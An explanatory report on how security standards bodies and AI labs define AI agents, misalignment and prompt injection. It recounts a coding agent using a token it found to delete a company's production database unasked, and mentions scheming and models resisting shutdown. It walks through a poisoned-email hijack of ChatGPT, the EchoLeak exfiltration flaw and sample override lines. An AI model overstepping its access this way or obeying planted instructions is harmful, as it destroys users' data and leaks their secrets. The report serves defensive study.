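# How Security Standards Bodies and AI Labs Shape Each Other's Vocabulary for AI Agent Safety

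## The organisations involved and the basic terms of security and alignment

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. Agents write and run code, send email and manage servers, so their errors can do damage directly. Security bodies and frontier labs both write guidance on preventing that damage. Security bodies, such as the volunteer project OWASP and the US agencies NIST and CISA, have long worked to protect computer systems against intruders. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable models, and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They employ both security staff and alignment researchers, who study whether a model does what its developers and users intended. The two communities share much of their vocabulary but do not always mean the same things by it.

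In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system on which developers test changes. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted at length in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent hit an obstacle there and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. A single request to Railway, completed in nine seconds, deleted the volume, which held production data, and its backups disappeared from view along with it.

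A security officer first wants to know how the agent was able to delete anything in production. Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a string that works as a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine. It was the broadest kind of token Railway issues and gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's interface accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately, although a person deleting the same volume through the company's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

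An alignment researcher starts with the agent's choice to delete. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and in Abdelwahab's interpretation, the agent treated it as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. When Crane asked for its reasons, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model's explanation after the event can be plausible without matching what led to the action.

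Crane's critics on social media said he had given the agent too much access. He replied, “Didn’t give it access, it found it,” Information Age reported in *Gone in 9 seconds*. The critics were talking about access and Crane about the agent's behaviour, which need different fixes. Narrowing the token's permissions would have prevented this deletion without making the agent any less ready to guess. A more cautious agent would have asked first, but a thief could still have taken the token from the file where it was stored.

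### Who writes the guidance and who must follow it

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an open community backed by a non-profit foundation. It says that almost everyone involved, including the board, is a volunteer, and that it is not affiliated with any technology company. It is best known for its Top 10 lists, each a short guide to the most serious risks in one kind of software. Its AI branch, the GenAI Security Project, publishes a list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models inside chatbots and most agents. In December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a second list, for agents. Companies do help fund the GenAI Security Project, though. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced four new sponsors, some of which sell products that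 address the listed risks. It also reported more than 30,000 members, counted on LinkedIn.

OWASP's lists are voluntary. OWASP describes its original Top 10, which covers web applications, as primarily an awareness document, but notes that companies have used it as a de facto industry standard since 2003. It warns them that the list is a bare minimum and that some of its risks are hard to test for.

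The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. It does measurement research and writes standards, but does not regulate companies. US law requires federal agencies to meet NIST's minimum security requirements, and they choose their safeguards from the catalogue in its Special Publication 800-53. Private firms adopt the same documents by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use. Much of the official vocabulary comes from NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them.

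The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates AI models and works with the labs. The Commerce Department created it in 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute. Its main text on agents so far is NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). Developers, deployers and security researchers had until 9 March to submit evidence. The request imposes no obligations, but CAISI may use the replies when it writes guidelines.

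The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue joint standards, which national standards bodies negotiate and vote on. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and auditors can certify a company against it. Requirements marked “shall” in these standards bind only those who claim to conform, unless a law or contract makes the standard compulsory.

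The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but its guidance on AI agents is advisory. CISA wrote that guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In the joint text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies “recommend” practices and refuse liability for anyone's reliance on the text in a closing disclaimer. They write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

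Frontier labs publish safety frameworks, descriptions of how their models should behave, reports on individual models, engineering advice for customers and submissions to governments. Most of these are promises or opinions that the company can revise. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The reply that Anthropic (2026) sent to CAISI in March is the fullest lab text on the definition of an agent. Anthropic is an interested party, since it sells agents and argues in the same letter against rules that would fix particular designs too early.

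### What counts as an AI agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts and illustrates them with an expense claim after a business trip. The model reads the receipts and plans the steps. Its tools, such as a connection to the company's expense software, let it read and file the claim. The harness, the software around the model, supplies instructions and limits, such as a rule never to submit anything without the user's confirmation. The environment is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach. More is at stake when the same agent runs on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

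These parts work in a loop in which the model acts, observes the result and adjusts. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, a fixed script stops with an error. An agent may detect that it lacks the limit, then pause and request approval to fetch the company's expense policy.

CAISI's definition has fewer parts. NIST's notice describes an agent system as one or more generative AI models combined with “scaffolding software”, which supplies tools that a model uses at its own discretion. Scaffolding is another name for the harness. CAISI limits its questions to systems that can cause persistent changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. It defines the environment as the location outside the agent where the agent's actions take place.

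The Five Eyes agencies include more components in their definition. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agentic system as containing an LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike older LLM systems, it can pursue a loosely specified objective, act autonomously and make long-term plans. The agencies also count privileges, meaning an agent's permissions to use tools and systems, among its key attributes. CAISI mentions permissions too, but treats them as controls that an operator would adjust.

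Anthropic told CAISI that the term "agent" has no settled definition yet, and called this in some ways a healthy sign. Its own definition has also changed. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) stressed agents' control over how to accomplish a task with minimal human input. The March 2026 letter described agents as AI systems that determine what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. A month later, *Trustworthy agents in practice* described an agent as an AI *model* that directs its own processes and tool use. Anthropic's use of "harness" varies too. That essay lists tools and harness as separate parts, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), from the same month, puts the tools inside the harness.

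All three agree that an agent has at its core a model that selects its own actions and has the means to perform them. They disagree about what else counts as part of the agent, which affects who has to fix which flaw. The PocketOS token was in a file on a developer's machine. Anthropic's four-part account counts that file as part of the agent, as a flaw in its environment, while CAISI's account places the flaw outside the agent, in the setting where it was deployed. A lab can train the model to be more careful, but only the customer can delete the token from the disk, and only the host can decide what a token permits.

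### The vocabulary of security

Security traditionally protects three properties of information and systems. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that those entitled to use it can do so when they need to. PocketOS lost availability, and Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails. It also lost integrity, because US law counts improper destruction as a loss of integrity. Confidentiality is harder to judge. Neither Railway nor Crane reported that an outsider had seen customer data, but the agent read and used a credential that, by Crane's account, no one had given it.

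The *attack surface* of a system is all the points where an attacker could get in or influence it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that every component of an agent adds to the attack surface. A web search, for example, puts text written by strangers into the model's input, where the model may treat it as an instruction. A *trust boundary* is a line where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and designers put their checks there. Railway had such a check, and a valid token was enough to pass it. The boundary is hard to draw inside an agent because the user's request and the text of a web page both reach the model as language.

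A *threat model* states what could cause harm, what could be harmed, how, and under which assumptions. In security practice the cause is usually an adversary with a motive and some means. A threat model for PocketOS might have described an extortionist who steals a token from a developer's laptop and deletes the database through Railway's interface. To guard against that, the company would have used a token with narrower permissions and kept separate backups. Both would have helped in the April 2026 incident, although it involved no extortionist. The Five Eyes agencies advise operators to build threat models from current catalogues, including OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques against AI systems.

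### Misalignment, safety and the other kind of threat model

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. The PocketOS deletion fits this definition because the agent used unintended means, although it was still pursuing the user's aim of finishing the staging task. Many alignment researchers would hesitate to call this misalignment, because they reserve the word for a model whose training has given it unintended goals that persist from task to task. They would call the deletion a bad guess. The security agencies use the word more loosely. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes under goal misalignment both agents that exploit a loophole in their goal and agents that merely misunderstand an ambiguous request.

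People usually distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm that a system does to people and their surroundings, while security concerns harm that somebody does on purpose, to the system or through it. In a chemical plant, guarding against a stuck valve is safety work and guarding against sabotage is security work. The distinction has never been this clear in AI, because people who call their field AI safety also study deliberate misuse, such as getting help with building weapons.

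CAISI's notice is about security, but the third class of risk it lists is the behaviour of *uncompromised* models, ones that no attacker has tampered with, where that behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. CAISI classifies risks by what is harmed, whereas the usual distinction between safety and security depends on who caused the harm. The PocketOS deletion is therefore a safety failure on the usual test and a security risk on CAISI's. The Five Eyes agencies also want operators to treat safety and security together, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components, even when every component works as designed.

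Alignment researchers also use the term "threat model", but they mean a path to harm, often one without an attacker. In a typical example, developers reward a model in training for passing tests, and the model learns to satisfy the tests rather than the person who wrote them. Later, in real work, it hides a failure because hiding failures earned reward in training. Every step needs evidence, as it would in a security analysis, but there is no adversary unless one counts the model itself.

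Anthropic used "threat model" in this wider sense when it told CAISI that NIST had drawn the boundaries of its documents “around a threat model that does not include the agent itself”. The complaint was about NIST's published frameworks, since CAISI's notice had already mentioned the uncompromised model two months earlier. Security vocabulary does not strictly exclude the wider sense, as NIST's general guidance on risk assessment has long counted human error and equipment failure as sources of threat, alongside hostile actors. The catalogues that practitioners use narrow the term. Someone who builds a threat model from MITRE ATLAS, for example, starts with a list of things attackers do.

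## How terms pass between standards bodies and AI labs

A security team that builds its threat model from MITRE ATLAS or an OWASP list also adopts that catalogue's names for the risks. Some of those names began in academic papers or alignment research, and some later appear in government guidance and commercial products. Evidence of this movement includes reviewers who work for two bodies, citations, companies' public comments, product findings that vendors tag with another body's risk codes, and national delegations' votes on standards.

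### OWASP's reviewers and the firms that cite it

A board of eleven outside experts reviewed OWASP's agentic Top 10 before its release in December 2025, according to the announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Apostol Vassilev leads NIST's work on adversarial AI. Peter Bryan and Dan Jones belong to Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Matt Saner works in security at Amazon Web Services, Hyrum Anderson at Cisco and Egor Pushkin at Oracle. Two more came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and one from Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. The last two were a security author and an adviser on AI ethics. None of the eleven came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

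Although they had no seat on the board, their employees may be among the hundreds of contributors OWASP counts. They also have an indirect link to the list through Saner, who sits on the board of the Coalition for Secure AI, whose founding members included all three companies. But *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) names mostly government bodies, banks, large corporate users and security firms as the organisations consulted. Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but they sent security specialists to the board. The list therefore mainly reflects the experience of people who host, buy and defend agents.

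Some of these people also write for governments. Vassilev is an author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. John Sotiropoulos, who chaired the agentic Top 10, is OWASP's lead in the consortium that NIST formed around the AI Safety Institute. He also wrote the British government's guide to implementing its code of practice on AI security. People who work for several bodies can bring a term from one to another without a citation.

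OWASP also reports that companies use its work. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to an earlier OWASP document on agent threats, an NVIDIA safety framework draws heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling, and AWS and Microsoft products refer to or incorporate OWASP's threat list. OWASP has an interest in reporting this, and a reference can be just a line in a bibliography. Products that incorporate the list probably spread its vocabulary further. If a scanner reports a problem as ASI03, OWASP's code for identity and privilege abuse, its users learn the category without reading the list.

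OWASP publishes its own mappings, which show where an entry in one scheme corresponds to an entry in another. Those that Sotiropoulos lists in the January 2026 slides lead mainly to other OWASP projects, such as the Top 10 for LLM applications and a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. He mentions AIUC-1, an outside certification scheme for agents, as a possible future mapping. For now, the mappings do more to keep OWASP's own vocabulary consistent than to connect it with other organizations' vocabularies. OWASP's vocabulary is not yet fully consistent, since the first risk on the list appears in the same slides as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack".

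OWASP volunteers proposed an Agentic Naming Service, a directory in which agents could look each other up and check each other's identity, much as browsers look up websites. GoDaddy put the proposal into production. In March 2026 GoDaddy was among the companies that wrote to NIST about agent identity, and it suggested that federal guidance include an "Agent Name Service" anchored in domain names. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it would profit if NIST adopted the suggestion.

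### From CAISI's request to new NIST guidance

GoDaddy's letter replied to the request for information on agent security that CAISI issued in January 2026. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, publicised the request in *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey for the Technology Policy Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three labs missing from OWASP's board, put their views to NIST directly by filing comments, as did Microsoft and Amazon. The labs also commented collectively through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026).

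The wording of the request influenced the replies. CAISI had already named specification gaming and misaligned objectives as risks, so these terms from alignment research had reached NIST before any lab commented. CAISI was previously the AI Safety Institute, which may explain how. It also referred commenters to several NIST documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework and the AI 100-2 taxonomy, so how often the replies cite NIST is poor evidence of how widely people use its vocabulary. Citations of OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and ISO/IEC 42001 are better evidence, because Wallsten and Oh Lam do not list these among the documents CAISI referred commenters to.

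A single filing can combine several vocabularies. The OpenID Foundation writes standards for logging in to websites and services. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the foundation's threat-modelling group built on an OWASP Top 10 and on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. For prompt injection, it deferred to NIST's taxonomy. For agents that nobody had attacked, it drew on alignment research and warned of "scheming", which it described as models strategically deceiving users or oversight systems to accomplish goals. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cited work by Palisade Research on models that resist being shut down. Neither organisation is a frontier lab, so alignment vocabulary can enter a security docket without a lab introducing it.

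Most commenters wanted NIST to extend the frameworks it already had. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade and research groups asked for overlays, which adapt an existing catalogue of safeguards to a particular technology. Banking and software associations similarly asked NIST to map new guidance to its existing publications, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An overlay keeps the definitions of its parent document unless its authors change them, so the commenters who requested overlays were in practice also asking NIST to keep the older security vocabulary. Anthropic and Microsoft wanted an exception for the definition of an incident, which they thought did not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

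Companies have commercial reasons to care about the wording. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts deciding negligence cases, federal buyers and insurers to use a voluntary NIST standard as a benchmark. They doubt that any one firm can dictate the text, because the commenters come from many layers of the industry. They worry more about the choice among rival designs for agent identity, because every other company would have to build products that work with the winner's design. Their argument is about designs, but it also applies to definitions. A NIST definition of agent identity that presupposed one company's kind of credential would favour that company.

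In May NIST published its overview of the comments as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). According to the abstract, commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help people share information and promote standards. The abstract mentions no agreement on terminology and no request for common definitions. Because the report records commenters' views, a term's appearance in it does not mean that NIST has adopted the term.

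In February 2026, while the comment period was still open, CAISI also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols for communication between agents, and research on agent security and identity. Many companies that commented wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials. NIST staff took up identity in a series of posts. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued in August that agentic AI needs a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The terms used in this work, such as identity, authentication and authorisation, come from an established branch of security.

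An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. By the next day, NIST had retitled its 2017 web page on AI *Super intelligence*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Because the definition is the same, the new label does not indicate how capable a system is, and an "SI agent" in a federal text from late 2026 is what the same officials called an "AI agent" that summer.

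The new label appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Its definition of an agent closely follows CAISI's from January. But in May the NSA and CISA had already endorsed the Five Eyes definition, which counts more components as part of the system. An agency's endorsement of a definition is therefore weak evidence that the agency has settled on it.

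The October guidance also introduced the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that break an operator's rules or safeguards without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Within days, the trade publication SecurityWeek covered the guidance under the headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), replacing the agencies' term with "rogue AI agents". OWASP also applies that phrase to agents that an attacker has compromised, which the agencies had left out of their definition. A reader who sees only the headline could easily assume that the guidance and OWASP's document cover the same thing.

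NIST has since returned to the vocabulary of attacks. On 9 November it released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft successor to AI 100-2. Maia Hamin wrote it with Vassilev and three others, one each from the UK AI Security Institute, a university and ElevenLabs, a voice software company. Hamin had also helped write the summary of comments, and Vassilev had reviewed OWASP's list, so between them they knew both texts well. In a bulletin, NIST (2026) said the draft focused on attacks on agentic systems and was consistent with the research literature, and hoped it would establish a "common language" for other standards. Comments are open until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A common language based on those categories will be more useful for discussing prompt injection than for discussing an agent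 that deletes a database unprompted.

### What the Five Eyes agencies cite

The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 contains the clearest citations from one body to another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling. They also advise organisations to align their safeguards for agents with NIST's guidance on zero trust, the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside its own network. Their reading list includes both of OWASP's Top 10 lists for AI, the ATLAS matrix and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

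The agencies cite no document by a frontier lab, but they advise defenders to work with major AI developers to collect threat information. They also say that industry reports focus more on misuse of platforms than on threats unique to agents. The labs' own reports on how criminals use their models would fit that description, though the agencies don't name any of them.

The citations are less independent than they look. Sotiropoulos chaired one of the two OWASP lists and helped found the other. The same reading list also recommends his implementation guide for the British government and a European standard that, by his account, now incorporates the guide. A reader who finds similar terms in these four texts might mistake one author's influence for agreement among four groups of experts.

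The agencies can cite a source without adopting its vocabulary. OWASP's best-known term for an over-equipped AI system, "excessive agency", does not appear in their guidance, which uses "excessive privileges" and "scope creep" instead. They do use "specification gaming", a term from alignment research, without giving a source. The agencies also warn that existing frameworks, such as OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications, concentrate on LLM weaknesses and may miss attacks specific to agents. Yet they recommend OWASP's agentic list, which OWASP wrote to fill that gap.

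### How ISO and IEC settle a definition

NIST and the Five Eyes agencies can publish a definition as soon as their own officials approve it. In slides for a March webinar, NIST (2026) contrasted such voluntary guidelines with standards in ISO's sense, which require consensus and approval by a recognised body. For AI terms, that body is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint ISO and IEC technical committee for information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts to write a draft in a working group. The members then comment on the draft until they reach broad agreement.

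The draft next goes to a formal ballot. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions are not counted. If 30 participating countries vote and eight of them object, the draft fails, even though the other 22 support it. A lab has no vote, but its employees can join a national delegation as experts and may write much of the text. They still need other countries' experts to agree to it.

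This procedure favours terms that people already use, as ISO/IEC 22989 shows. SC 42's vocabulary standard appeared in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. The idea came from AI textbooks, which had described agents as things that perceive and act since the 1990s. The definition covers both the agent that deleted PocketOS's database and a robot vacuum cleaner. It doesn't mention permissions, tools or language models, the topics that security bodies most want to discuss. SC 42 later began work on an amendment to cover generative AI.

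ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard published in December 2023, takes its AI vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989 and has no separate set of controls for agents. A company can therefore be certified under 42001 without an auditor checking any agent-specific requirement.

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to the work of the security bodies in this report because it gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It belongs to SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, and reached the draft ballot in 2025. Its stated scope is AI systems in general. On the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project from the one that publishes the AI Top 10 lists, the volunteers write that their guide "shaped" both 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. They are advertising their work, and the page does not identify which passages they influenced. But the claim is plausible, because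 a committee that needs agreed wording has good reason to start from a text that practitioners know.

ISO's terms also spread to other bodies. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework describes an AI system as "an engineered or machine-based system". ISO/IEC 22989 uses "engineered", the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses "machine-based", and NIST credits both. Japan's national committee for SC 42 also commented on CAISI's request, so people who work on ISO's definitions had a say while NIST was still collecting views. NIST, in turn, has a Zero Drafts project to prepare early texts for standards organisations to develop. On agents, ISO has so far mostly standardised terms that others coined. This still matters because laws and contracts can refer to an ISO definition, and an outdated one is slow to replace.

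### What a shared word proves about influence

A shared term is weak evidence of borrowing if it is old. Labs and security bodies both recommend "least privilege", but security engineers have used the phrase since the 1970s, so neither group needed to learn it from the other. More distinctive wording is better evidence. The Five Eyes agencies list "communication poisoning" among the ways to compromise an agent, and OWASP's 2025 catalogue of agent threats has an entry for "agent communication poisoning". The agencies cite OWASP elsewhere in the same document, so borrowing is by far the most likely explanation.

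The word "control" in "SI control incident" is harder to trace. In security, a control is any safeguard, and NIST has catalogued hundreds. Among alignment researchers, AI control means safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to defeat them. The October definition fits both senses, since it covers damage to an operator's "policies, controls, or security measures" by an agent acting without instruction. The word may reflect either tradition, or both.

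Anthropic and Microsoft asked NIST in March for a new definition of an incident, and NIST and its partners published one seven months later. The labs may well have prompted it, but the timing is at most suggestive. Officials applying the old definition to an agent that nobody had attacked would have run into the same difficulty, and could have reached a similar answer without reading either company's letter.

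A term can lose its original meaning even when its source is clear. The OpenID Foundation credits "scheming" to research but discusses it under the heading of unpredictable behaviour. Alignment researchers mean something more systematic, a model that hides its aims in order to pursue them. Such a model might behave very predictably whenever it thinks it is being watched. A security team that treats scheming as unpredictability will look for erratic agents and could miss one that behaves well in every test.

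## Prompt injection and agent hijacking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore its directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did. A day after Goodside posted the trick, the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, called it a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". The security company Preamble had already reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

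Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on programs that query databases using the language SQL. A vulnerable program pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command. An attacker can type a username that ends the command early and adds another, such as an order to delete the table, and the database runs both. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so the database never treats the username as code. Programs built on GPT-3 also pasted instructions and user input into a single string, and Willison hoped that models would one day accept instructions and data as separate inputs.

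Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. One OpenAI model already had two separate inputs, but attacks placed in the second still worked. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post that introduced the term, saying that separate inputs were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the language models of the time.

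In Goodside's example, the attacker is the person using the program and the victim is the developer who wrote its instructions. Once assistants began to read email and web pages, a stranger could plant instructions in them for somebody else's assistant to find. Researchers called this *indirect* prompt injection in 2023, and most guidance on agents is about this form.

The definitions have since diverged. OWASP ranks prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications and defines it broadly, as input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. NIST's AI 100-2 stays closer to Willison, describing an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it most narrowly, as an attack by a third party who is "not the user nor the AI". Under that definition, Goodside's demonstration would not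 count as prompt injection when the person typing is the user. However, OpenAI does not apply the definition consistently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 also cover injections typed directly into the chat.

### How a poisoned email takes over an agent

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email with which outside researchers attacked ChatGPT in 2025. The attack works in five steps:

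1. The attacker sends the victim a friendly message about "restructuring materials" with a list of errands. One errand is to find an employee's name and address in another email. Further down, the message states that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles, and tells it where to submit the details.
2. The victim, who need not have opened the message, asks ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process.
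3. The harness fetches the emails and adds their text to the model's input, alongside the developer's instructions and the victim's request. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes.
4. The model predicts what should come next. The errands in the email resemble the task it is already doing, so looking up the name and address and submitting them is a plausible continuation.
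5. The harness carries out the submission with the victim's own access. The victim may see only an ordinary summary of the day's mail.

In testing, this attack succeeded half the time. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. The message contains no obvious giveaway such as "ignore previous instructions". OpenAI says filters meant to screen an agent's input usually miss messages like this, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

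EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security researchers disclosed in June 2025 (CVE-2025-32711), worked in much the same way. The researchers worded the attack email as if for a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's injection filter. When the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot placed confidential data in the web address of an image, and the victim's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes this as data theft with zero user interaction, although the victim did have to ask Copilot the question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected, and no theft through EchoLeak is known.

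### Jailbreaking, agent hijacking and goal hijack

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a simpler example that helps to separate the terms. A recruiter's program uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Suppose the program can only display a score. This is still indirect prompt injection by any definition, because the candidate has no access to the system and the model follows the instruction in the CV.

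Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means a user persuading a model to break its own rules, for instance to explain how to build a weapon. Approving a CV breaks no such rule, and the recruiter never asked for anything improper. In RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Willison says people often confuse moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, with security, which keeps an attacker from making it leak data or misuse tools. A model could refuse every question about weapons and still approve the CV. OWASP nevertheless classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so a company that reports progress on prompt injection, OWASP's top risk, may have worked mainly on moderation.

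CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, defines *agent hijacking* as a type of indirect prompt injection in which planted instructions cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. The CV does not cause agent hijacking either, because the program takes no actions. If the recruiter gives the program tools to book interviews and send email, the same hidden line can hijack it, which OWASP's agentic list would also call *agent goal hijack*. OWASP's term is broader and includes forged messages from other agents and commands that an attacker types directly. If a candidate used the recruiting agent's own chat window to persuade it to change its goal, that would be goal hijack under OWASP's definition but not agent hijacking under CAISI's, because nobody planted anything in the data.

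CAISI has since blurred its own distinction. Its 2026 post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking as "also known as indirect prompt injection". Read literally, that makes the CV that merely changes a score a case of hijacking, although no agent is involved. The looser wording does little harm in a post about agents, but anyone who counts incidents will get different totals under the two definitions.

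### What the tests have measured

CAISI ran its 2025 tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. An agent with access to imitation email, banking, travel or Slack tools receives a legitimate task from a user. The testers plant a second, malicious task in data the agent must read, and they count a hijacking if the agent completes it. The agent CAISI tested ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's stock attacks.

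The strongest stock attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the email and calendar tasks and testing them on held-out ones. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know the victim's set-up in detail. The model resisted familiar attacks far better than unfamiliar ones, which a test using only familiar attacks would not have shown.

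CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attacker's success. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 failures in a row would almost never happen, so some of the tasks must have stayed hard however often the attacker tried. CAISI therefore advised testers to report each task separately. The model tested is now two years old, but later tests still emphasize new attacks and repeated attempts.

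A much larger test followed in late 2025, when the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK institute and several labs. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier Gray Swan contest, held that spring, drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025).

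An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and kept any sign of it out of its reply to the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Because of the concealment rule, the published rates understate how often agents obeyed the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its published rate, and in almost half of those cases its reply did not meet the concealment rule.

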